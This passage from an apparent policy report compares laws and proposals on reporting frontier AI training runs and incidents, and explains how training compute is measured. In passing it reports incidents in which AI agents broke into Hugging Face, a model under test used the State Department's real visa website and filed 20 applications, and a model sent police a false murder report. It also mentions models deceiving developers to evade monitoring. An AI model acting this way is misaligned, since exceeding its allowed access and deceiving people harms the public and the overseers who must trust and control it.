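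The Act has a more serious gap for models that a developer never intends to sell. The duty falls on a "provider", which the Act defines as a company that develops a model and places it on the market. A company that trains a very large model only for its own research could therefore claim that it is not a provider. The Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but a preamble does not bind companies as an article does. This gap matters more as developers use unreleased models more within their own companies.

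The Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Companies that signed the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act promise an initial report within two days if a model is involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

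### What the Commission can ask for

The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess their compliance with the Act. The documentation must include training compute and training time, so a request can fill some of the gaps in a notification. In October 2026 the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

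A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A company that ignores it, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $10,000 under the 2024 proposal.

Article 91 resembles a study order in that the Commission does not have to suspect a violation. But the Commission's questions must serve an assessment of compliance with the AI Act, whereas the FTC can study almost any aspect of an industry's business. Article 91 also applies only to the model's developer, so the Commission cannot use it to obtain a compute provider's records and compare them with the developer's figure.

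### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to a company once it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but it doesn't require the company to report that training has started. Companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services incident reports within 15 days and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. A summary might reveal that a new model exists, but probably only once the company's staff are using it.

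California's law also defines an incident narrowly, counting a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the platform disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that the agents ran on its own models, one of them unreleased. Arnold and Llerena argue that the case shows the need for better rules on sharing information. The breach would probably not count as a loss of control under California's definition, because it injured nobody.

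New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act also requires large developers to register by filing a statement with details such as their addresses, main owners and contact people. Registration was due to begin in November 2026. The statements give the state a list of companies to question, which California lacks, but they do not cover the companies' current training runs.

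Illinois has enacted SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). An auditor may well see records of training runs while checking a developer's safety procedures, but a yearly audit would give poor advance notice, since a run of three or four months can begin and end between two audits. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on whistleblowers and on how companies handle reports of risk internally.

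Utah came close to adopting a similar duty in HB 286, which had a threshold of 10^26 operations and would have given developers 15 days to report incidents to a state office. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it next session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

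### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold the government sets by decree, currently 10^26 operations, with some further conditions. The companies responsible must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. They must also submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which decides the form of the submission.

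The ministry therefore learns how a company manages risk, but Article 32 does not require the company to tell it about a training run. The ministry can demand documents and carry out inspections if it suspects a violation or receives a complaint, so this power is closer to a civil investigative demand than to a study order. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

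### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill was still in committee in early December and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later refinement as well as the original run, a point the 2024 proposal left open. The bill sorts developers by size, using their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous three years.

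| Group | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and summarise risks from internal use every three months |
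| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed body to assess their safety work continuously |

Registration is the part that most resembles a record of who is training large models. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file, and would owe $10,000 for each day it did so without one. The statement would contain only the company's names, offices, main owners and three contact people. The developer would have to renew it every year, or earlier if its details changed or it transferred ownership of a frontier model. It would not have to file a new statement when it started another training run, however large.

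Even a newly qualifying developer could register late in its training run. After an initial year, the bill gives a developer 90 days to register from when it first qualifies. If a company that already meets the financial tests starts its first run above the threshold on 1 March, it has until 30 May to register, and a 100-day run would end on 9 June. The company might also claim that it does not yet qualify, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with the required compute and is already available or in use in commerce.

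A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is wider than California's. It includes any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, and any theft of a model's weights. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

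The Hugging Face breach would therefore probably have been reportable as a loss of control. But the bill does not define that phrase, so developers and officials could disagree about less dramatic cases. Failure to report could cost up to $1 million a day.

The licensed bodies that assess very large developers would have access to unredacted records and would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. They might know about a run long before the government did. If such a body concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend work on the model, which is an odd power to grant without also requiring developers to report that development has started.

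The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold and the financial tests but not lower them. The bill tells officials to consider more efficient training methods, which would often be a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a developer learned to train an equally dangerous model with a third of the compute, a run that once needed 1.5 × 10^26 operations would need only 5 × 10^25, and the law would no longer cover it. Officials could not change that without a new act of Congress. The limit does protect smaller developers from a gradual expansion of the rules, and it may have made the bill easier for Republicans to support.

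As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. The sponsors aimed this clause at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause would probably also prevent a state from requiring advance notice of training runs, which the bill itself would not require.

### The November rewrite and rival proposals

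In November Trahan began revising the bill, and she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays Politico's report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan released a summary on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

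These additions could bring the reports closer to training by requiring developers to explain something about how they make models, including unreleased ones. Whether officials would learn of a training run in time depends on wording that has not yet been written. A report before each large run that relied heavily on AI systems would give much more warning than a yearly statement about how much research those systems do.

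In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a related framework, under which companies would tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal is meant for lawmakers and has no legal force.

Anthropic has its own draft bill. In early December, the newsletter writer thezvi noted in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also published an essay listing five things that AI legislation should contain. A draft from a developer that asks for regulation deserves a close reading, because a duty modelled on the developer's existing practice would cost it less than it would cost its rivals. This interest is not a reason to reject the draft.

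Two other bills would create narrower duties. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train, at the prices American cloud companies charge, and that earned an operator offering them to others at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But the bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. It therefore might not have required a report of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

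Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican Senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a transparency bill on 24 September that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

The next Congress may be more willing to act, but President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. Lau and colleagues report that from January the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House of Representatives. If all of them supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a strong general law would struggle to win veto-proof majorities,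 but sees signs that mandatory incident reporting might win them. A duty to report training runs does not yet have comparable support.

### The October 2026 demand for incident reports

The White House took up incident reporting before Congress had passed any legislation on it. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the administration's unpublished framework for overseeing advanced AI contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models caused before release.

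On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and used the real one. The department processed none of the applications. In another incident, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

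The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, responded by telling all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this a national security obligation and said it would not tolerate delay. But its statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). Published accounts of the statement also don't name a law that would make the duty binding, and a task force cannot create a legal duty just by announcing it. A week later, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) described mandatory reporting as something the task force was still considering.

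Companies may well comply even if the October statement itself could not be the basis for a fine, because staying quiet about a serious incident would be risky. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of the task force's four leaders, and his agency was then preparing its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commerce Department could also send questions under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

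The task force first met formally on 15 October, when it adopted its charter and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The charter's adoption started a 120-day period for the task force's recommendations, which are therefore due by 12 February 2027, or by 1 February if the period began when Trump created the task force on 4 October.

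The White House task force's plans for its review give little reason to expect a duty to report training runs. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* describes a review of how companies report breaches, hacks and successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It says the task force would seek improvements under existing law and prefers voluntary standards. By November the task force had also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for security incidents for 12 months so that companies would report more openly, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

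### Which duties give advance notice of a run

The table shows these measures as of early December 2026. Under several of them, officials could learn of a training run if an incident occurred during it. The last column shows whether they would learn of a run without an incident.

| Measure | Status | What triggers a report | Recipient and deadline | Would officials hear of a large run before it finishes? |
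|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Knowing that a model will exceed 10^25 operations | European Commission, within two weeks | Yes, with some doubt about models for internal use only |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | In use | A request from the Commission | European Commission, by the date in the request | Only if the Commission asks at the right time |
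| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A critical incident; risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; every three months | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027; registration due to begin earlier | Being a large developer; a safety incident | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours for incidents | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | The yearly audit, among other duties | Audit once a year | Apparently not |
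| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Managing the risks of a system above the threshold | Ministry of Science and ICT, on terms the ministry sets | No |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | In House committee | Being a large developer; a critical incident; risks from internal use | Commerce Department, within 72 hours for incidents and every three months for risks | No |
| FRONTIER Act, November rewrite | Summary published; no bill text by late November | Also the use of AI to build AI | Not yet clear | Possibly, depending on the text |
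| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Proposal only | Using AI to develop new models | Federal government; timing unclear | Possibly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | An incident outside testing | Department of Homeland Security, within 15 days | No |
| Super Intelligence Force demand | Issued in October 2026, without stated penalties | An incident involving a model | Federal government, immediately | No |

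## Which training runs to cover, and how compute is measured

Most of these laws apply only above a compute threshold, so a developer has to work out how much compute a run will take, preferably before starting it. One standard calculation uses the chips and the time they run, and the other uses the size of the model and the amount of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either.

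### Counting from the hardware

The hardware calculation multiplies four numbers:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed of one chip × share of that peak achieved

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second if the chips achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a 90-day run takes about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The run passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about three days and the usual American threshold of 10^26 after about 29 days.

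After a run, a developer knows from its logs how many chips it used and for how long. Before the run, it can only estimate these figures, because chips fail and engineers sometimes restart a run from a saved copy. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer can calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Manufacturers also advertise speeds twice as high as these, which the chip reaches only by skipping zeros. A developer that takes the wrong figure from the data sheet can miscalculate its compute by a factor of two or four.

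The share of peak performance that the chips achieve is usually the least certain number. Monitoring software often shows how much of the time a chip was busy, which can exceed 90 per cent even if the chip performs fewer than half the operations it could. The guidelines specify the average "GPU utilisation", which a developer could take to mean either measure. In one example, the European Commission assumes that a language model was trained for 370,000 H100-hours at 50 per cent of peak performance, and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35 per cent, the result would be about 4.6 × 10^23.

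### Counting from the model

The other calculation is an approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A developer divides its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before the run, so this method suits a report on a planned run.

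Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Only active parameters count because many recent models use just some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 10^13 parameters in total, a developer that counted all of them would overstate the compute tenfold.

The token count has to include repeats. One model in the Commission's examples was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about ten trillion tokens in total. An estimate based only on the dataset's size would understate the training compute by a factor of 164.

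The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. For a large model, this work adds a few per cent when passages are 8,000 tokens long, but at a million tokens it could exceed everything the formula includes. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the omission is negligible if the model's parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. Almost every language model meets that condition, even when the omitted work is large. The footnote seems to contain a slip, because the 2020 research behind the formula compares the passage length with the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), which is far smaller than its parameter count.

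The two methods are most useful together. Pre-training the example model would take the example cluster about 35 days, leaving 55 of the 90 days unexplained. The developer may have spent them on later training, work lost in crashes or another model. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers report both figures so that officials can see such differences.

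The European Commission wants compute estimates to be accurate to within 30 per cent and given to two significant figures. If a developer reports 2.3 × 10^25, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25, and a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 may already be over the threshold. The guidelines tell developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their total. A 30 per cent margin is tolerable because, if the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, it rises by that much in about two months. Disagreements about what to include can change the total much more.

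### What belongs in the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. The Commission may revise the list of exclusions, but its guidelines currently apply the rule to particular activities as follows.

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and later training that adjusts the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
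| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Training a parent model that the new model learns to imitate | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that grade answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
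| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

In reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training, a model attempts problems and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. If the example model writes 64 answers of 10,000 tokens to each of a million problems, writing them takes about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, and training on them takes another 3.8 × 10^24. The total is about 4 per cent of the compute for pre-training. With ten million problems, it would be over 40 per cent. The guidelines do not mention these practice answers, but the general rule and the treatment of synthetic data both suggest that they count.

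In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that later training used little compute, and that later training was impractical to measure because other companies keep fine-tuning the same model. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share they knew of for later training was about 14 per cent. In 2025 Heim co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which recommends counting all compute that directly adjusts a released model's parameters. That now seems the better rule, since leaving out reinforcement learning would exempt a large and growing amount of compute.

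Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed that the United States compromise by counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They chose this level because fine-tuning with 14.4 per cent of the original compute produced a statistically significant performance improvement of about 2 per cent. But a developer could stop at 14 per cent and count none of it. Counting the compute from every stage is simpler and harder to exploit.

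When a developer trains a new model on synthetic data, generating samples that are later discarded can account for most of the total compute. If the example model generates 10^13 tokens and its developer keeps the best tenth, generating them alone takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. A developer could avoid counting this compute by publishing the data, but few are likely to do so because their competitors would get the data too.

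Developers can use distillation to train a small model to imitate a larger one. Training a model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens takes only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model may perform almost as well as a larger one that took twenty times as much compute. If the larger model generated all those tokens as private data, that would add 2 × 10^25 FLOP and put the small model over the EU threshold. Generating only 1 per cent of them would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP, leaving the small model below the threshold.

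Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that officials allow for a compute saving of up to tenfold when they assess such models, which would raise this one's compute figure to 6 × 10^25. They admit that their estimates of the saving come from experiments designed for other purposes. Requiring developers to name the parent model would be simpler, because officials could then look up its compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, saving 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. The Commission's guidelines, published later, partly deal with this by counting the compute behind reused parameters, but they make no allowance for the saving itself.

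**Experiments and lost work.** Leaving out experiments makes it easier to compare finished models, but it excludes much of what large developers do with their chips. A developer could carry out fifty experimental runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and report none of them. A study order is better suited to finding out about such runs. The guidelines have no specific rule for work lost when a run crashes. If the example cluster lost 5 per cent of its work this way, the loss would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold.

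In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could generally use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming responsible. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, the limit would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than the American threshold for an entire model.

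If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is much lower, at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk. A company that knew the size of the original run could therefore be allowed fifty times more compute than one that did not. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a more sensible fixed limit. It would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

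**Split runs.** A developer that trains one model at several sites can add up the compute. This is harder for compute providers, because each sees only its own share. If a developer divided the 3.1 × 10^26 run equally among four providers, each would see about 7.8 × 10^25 and none would have to report at a threshold of 10^26. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies this lack of combined records as the main weakness of monitoring through providers. The threshold for providers should therefore be lower than the one for developers.

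When several companies share a training run, a rule is needed for who reports it. If a consortium releases a model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. If one company pre-trains a model and sells it to another for refinement, their contract should require the seller to disclose the compute it used. Otherwise the buyer will not know the total compute.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore does not change the total for a given model, but the cluster can reach a threshold in about half the time. Less precise operations should arguably count for less, but officials would then need a conversion table that they update for each generation of chips.

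### The argument over compute thresholds

Measuring compute carefully is of little use if compute is a poor guide to which models deserve attention. Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter partly because it is hard to game, since a developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold will usually end up with a less capable model. Large runs are also expensive, so the paperwork falls mostly on companies that can afford it.

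In a 2024 paper, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could soon be obsolete. In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, she wrote that many techniques greatly improve a model but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add nothing to training compute. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, since they are only a first filter.

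Later events have supported part of Hooker's criticism. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, although GPT-5 was generally more capable. OpenAI apparently put more of its effort into reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and abilities has weakened.

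Whether this makes a threshold fail depends on where the threshold is set. Both models very probably passed 10^25, so the EU's threshold would have covered both, even though the weaker model used more compute. It is less certain that both passed 10^26, so a law with that threshold could have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. A threshold well below the compute of the largest runs is safer, because small differences between the leading models don't affect which ones it covers.

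Developers can also compensate for less training with more inference, the computing a finished model does to produce answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally require 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or tries each problem many times. None of the threshold rules it reviews imposes a duty on inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can usually replace about 99 per cent of training compute, and they would like thresholds to account for this.

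Counting the compute a model uses to answer questions toward a training threshold would be difficult, because a developer cannot know before training how long its customers will let the model think. The cost of longer thinking also limits the danger. If an answer normally costs one cent, using a thousand times as much compute raises that to $10, which is affordable for one important problem but not for millions of routine ones. Anyone who wanted to do this on a large scale would need a large cluster, so a duty to report clusters would cover some of the cases that a training threshold misses.

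Small specialised models are harder to cover with a compute threshold. ESM3, a biology model, was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it because of its other properties. Someone has to notice such a model first, and a lower threshold for biological models would make that more likely.

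Critics also object that the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds are arbitrary, which is true in the sense that nothing changes suddenly at a power of ten. How much a slightly misplaced threshold matters depends on the duty it triggers. If a harmless model just exceeds a threshold that requires only a short notice, its developer loses some hours of staff time. The objection is much stronger if the threshold triggers months of testing or delays a release.

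### Spending, clusters and capability

A law can instead select companies by their spending or revenue. This avoids many arguments about individual models, because a covered company could be required to report its experiments and unreleased models too. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. But a new laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, so spending is a better test than revenue for a duty that concerns training.

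As computing gets cheaper, a training run of a given size can fall below a fixed dollar threshold. SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The example cluster uses about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and the bill would have applied, but at $1.25 it costs about $87 million and would have been exempt.

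Cluster capacity can be measured before a run because the hardware already exists. But a cluster can serve customers as well as train models, and a developer can use a smaller cluster for longer. The example cluster, rated at exactly 10^20 operations per second, would have just missed the Commerce Department's 2024 threshold, which covered only clusters above 10^20.

Of the possible criteria, measured capability is closest to what officials care about. An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to match the test results of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This rule would have continued to cover equally capable models as training became more efficient, but developers would have had to predict test results and could have disagreed about which tests to use. Developers can't run the tests until there is a model to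 test, which is too late to give advance notice of a training run.

Some researchers prefer effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, 5 × 10^25 operations performed with it count as 10^26. Erben and colleagues warn that the experiments needed to measure such improvements are prohibitively expensive.

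A reporting duty would probably work best if it used spending to decide which companies must report and a fairly low compute threshold to decide which of their runs to list. Officials would then also learn about efficient models from the largest developers, while a university that crossed the compute threshold once would not have to report. Biological models would still need a separate threshold.

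### How many models pass the thresholds

Public forecasts of model numbers have been reasonable so far, but they are getting harder to check. Epoch AI projected early on that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's data and none above 10^26. xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI places above 10^26, in February 2025, so the projection was only slightly early.

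By June 2025, Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP had passed 30. In May 2025, it had projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. No public count in late 2026 is complete enough to test these projections, because most leading developers no longer disclose their training compute.

The method behind the public list adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well on tests as the weakest models known to have passed 10^25 FLOP, such as the original GPT-4, and then estimated their compute. As training becomes more efficient, more models can reach those scores with less compute. Researchers also cannot fairly use such a list to test whether compute predicts ability, because Epoch AI selected the models partly by ability.

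### Moving the threshold

A threshold that covers only the largest models when lawmakers choose it will soon cover many more. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2025, classed 10^26 FLOP as above the frontier, 10^25 as at the frontier and 10^24 as below it. Four months later xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with about five times the highest of these amounts.

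Officials have good reason to lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, because developers can then reach a given ability with less compute. They have good reason to raise it if they learn that older models are harmless or find that they have too many models to examine. Erben and colleagues therefore ask whether a threshold should identify the newest models or every model with a particular level of ability. An office that wants advance notice of new abilities needs to identify the newest models, so it can let the threshold rise with the compute used in the largest runs.

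One proposal is to review the threshold twice a year or tie it to the size of the largest known run, for example at a tenth of that size. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. An automatic rule avoids a political fight over each change, but officials need to know the size of the largest run. If they learned it from a confidential report and published the new threshold, competitors could multiply by ten to work out the confidential figure. Tying the threshold to the general growth trend instead would avoid revealing it.

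Who has the power to change a threshold also affects how quickly it can be changed. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature, according to Baker Botts.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 now, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That makes sense for testing and risk assessments, which take a lot of expert time, but the case is weaker for a notice containing a few figures. The EU could keep 10^25 for notices and require the more demanding work only above 10^26. Officials could then also watch the models in between for signs that the higher threshold was missing something important.

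## What a report contains, when it is due and how it is checked

Suppose a developer plans to train a general model on 100,000 rented chips from 1 March to 29 May 2027. As in the earlier example, the run uses about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days and passes 10^26 on day 29, which is 29 March. How officials can respond depends on what the developer must report and when.

### The model report

A report on this run might look like this.

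| Field | Example entry | Decision it serves | Could it go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible company | Legal name, parent company, two contacts | Whom to question or penalise | No |
| Site and cluster | Texas; 100,000 H100 chips; name of the compute provider | Whose records to compare with the report | Only the exact address |
| Planned compute | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Whether the duty applies and how many testers to assign | No |
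| Actual compute | Blank until the run ends | Whether to question the developer's estimate; where to set the threshold | No |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May; first internal use in June | When testers must be free | No |
| Kind of training | Pre-training, then reinforcement learning; no parent model | Which specialists to assign | No, but a few tick-boxes would do |
| Security of the parameters | Name of a published standard; date of the last outside check | Whether to press for better protection before the model exists | Only the detailed description |
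| Tests planned | Biology and hacking, in late May, by staff and one outside laboratory | Which tests the government should run itself | Yes, if another law already requires it |
| Use of AI in the work | AI agents wrote most of the training code; staff approved each launch | Whether to look more closely at how the company does research | Yes |

An office that prepares testers could start work knowing only the company, the cluster, the planned compute and the dates. The date of first internal use is worth adding because a developer's staff may use a model weeks before customers can.

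The 2024 proposal asked for much more about security because the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to know which models were secure enough for products essential to national defence. An office preparing testers does not need as much detail as a buyer of military software. A full description of a developer's defences would also help anyone who stole the report, so naming a security standard instead is safer.

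The first report can cover only plans, because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. Plans are still useful, because if a developer plans no biology tests for a model that reads scientific papers, the government can prepare its own. Under the 2024 proposal, developers would report the results of tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and models that copy themselves. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended expanding the quarterly reports to give a truer picture of test results and safety practices. This information would fit naturally in a closing report after the run.

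The field on AI use is the hardest to make useful. Almost every developer now uses AI to write code, so asking whether they do would reveal little. A narrower question, such as whether AI systems launched any experiments without a person's approval, would give officials something to follow up. But the answer describes how the whole company works and may be the same for ten runs, so it belongs in a yearly report rather than in the report on each run.

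The form leaves out the training data and the number of parameters, which competitors would most like to see. Officials therefore cannot check the reported compute by calculating it from the model's size. An auditor could do that calculation at the developer's office without taking the figures away.

### Four possible deadlines

The next table applies four timing rules to the example run. The periods allowed for filing are assumptions, chosen to resemble existing rules.

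| Timing | When officials hear | What they learn | Time until training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice 30 days before the start | 30 January 2027 | Planned compute, cluster and dates | 119 days |
| Notice within 14 days of passing 10^26 FLOP | 12 April 2027 | Compute so far and the expected end | 47 days |
| Quarterly report on past activity, due 15 days after the quarter | 15 April 2027 | The run had reached about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP by 31 March | 44 days |
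| Annual report, due the following 31 January | 31 January 2028 | A finished run and its total compute | None; it ended 247 days earlier |

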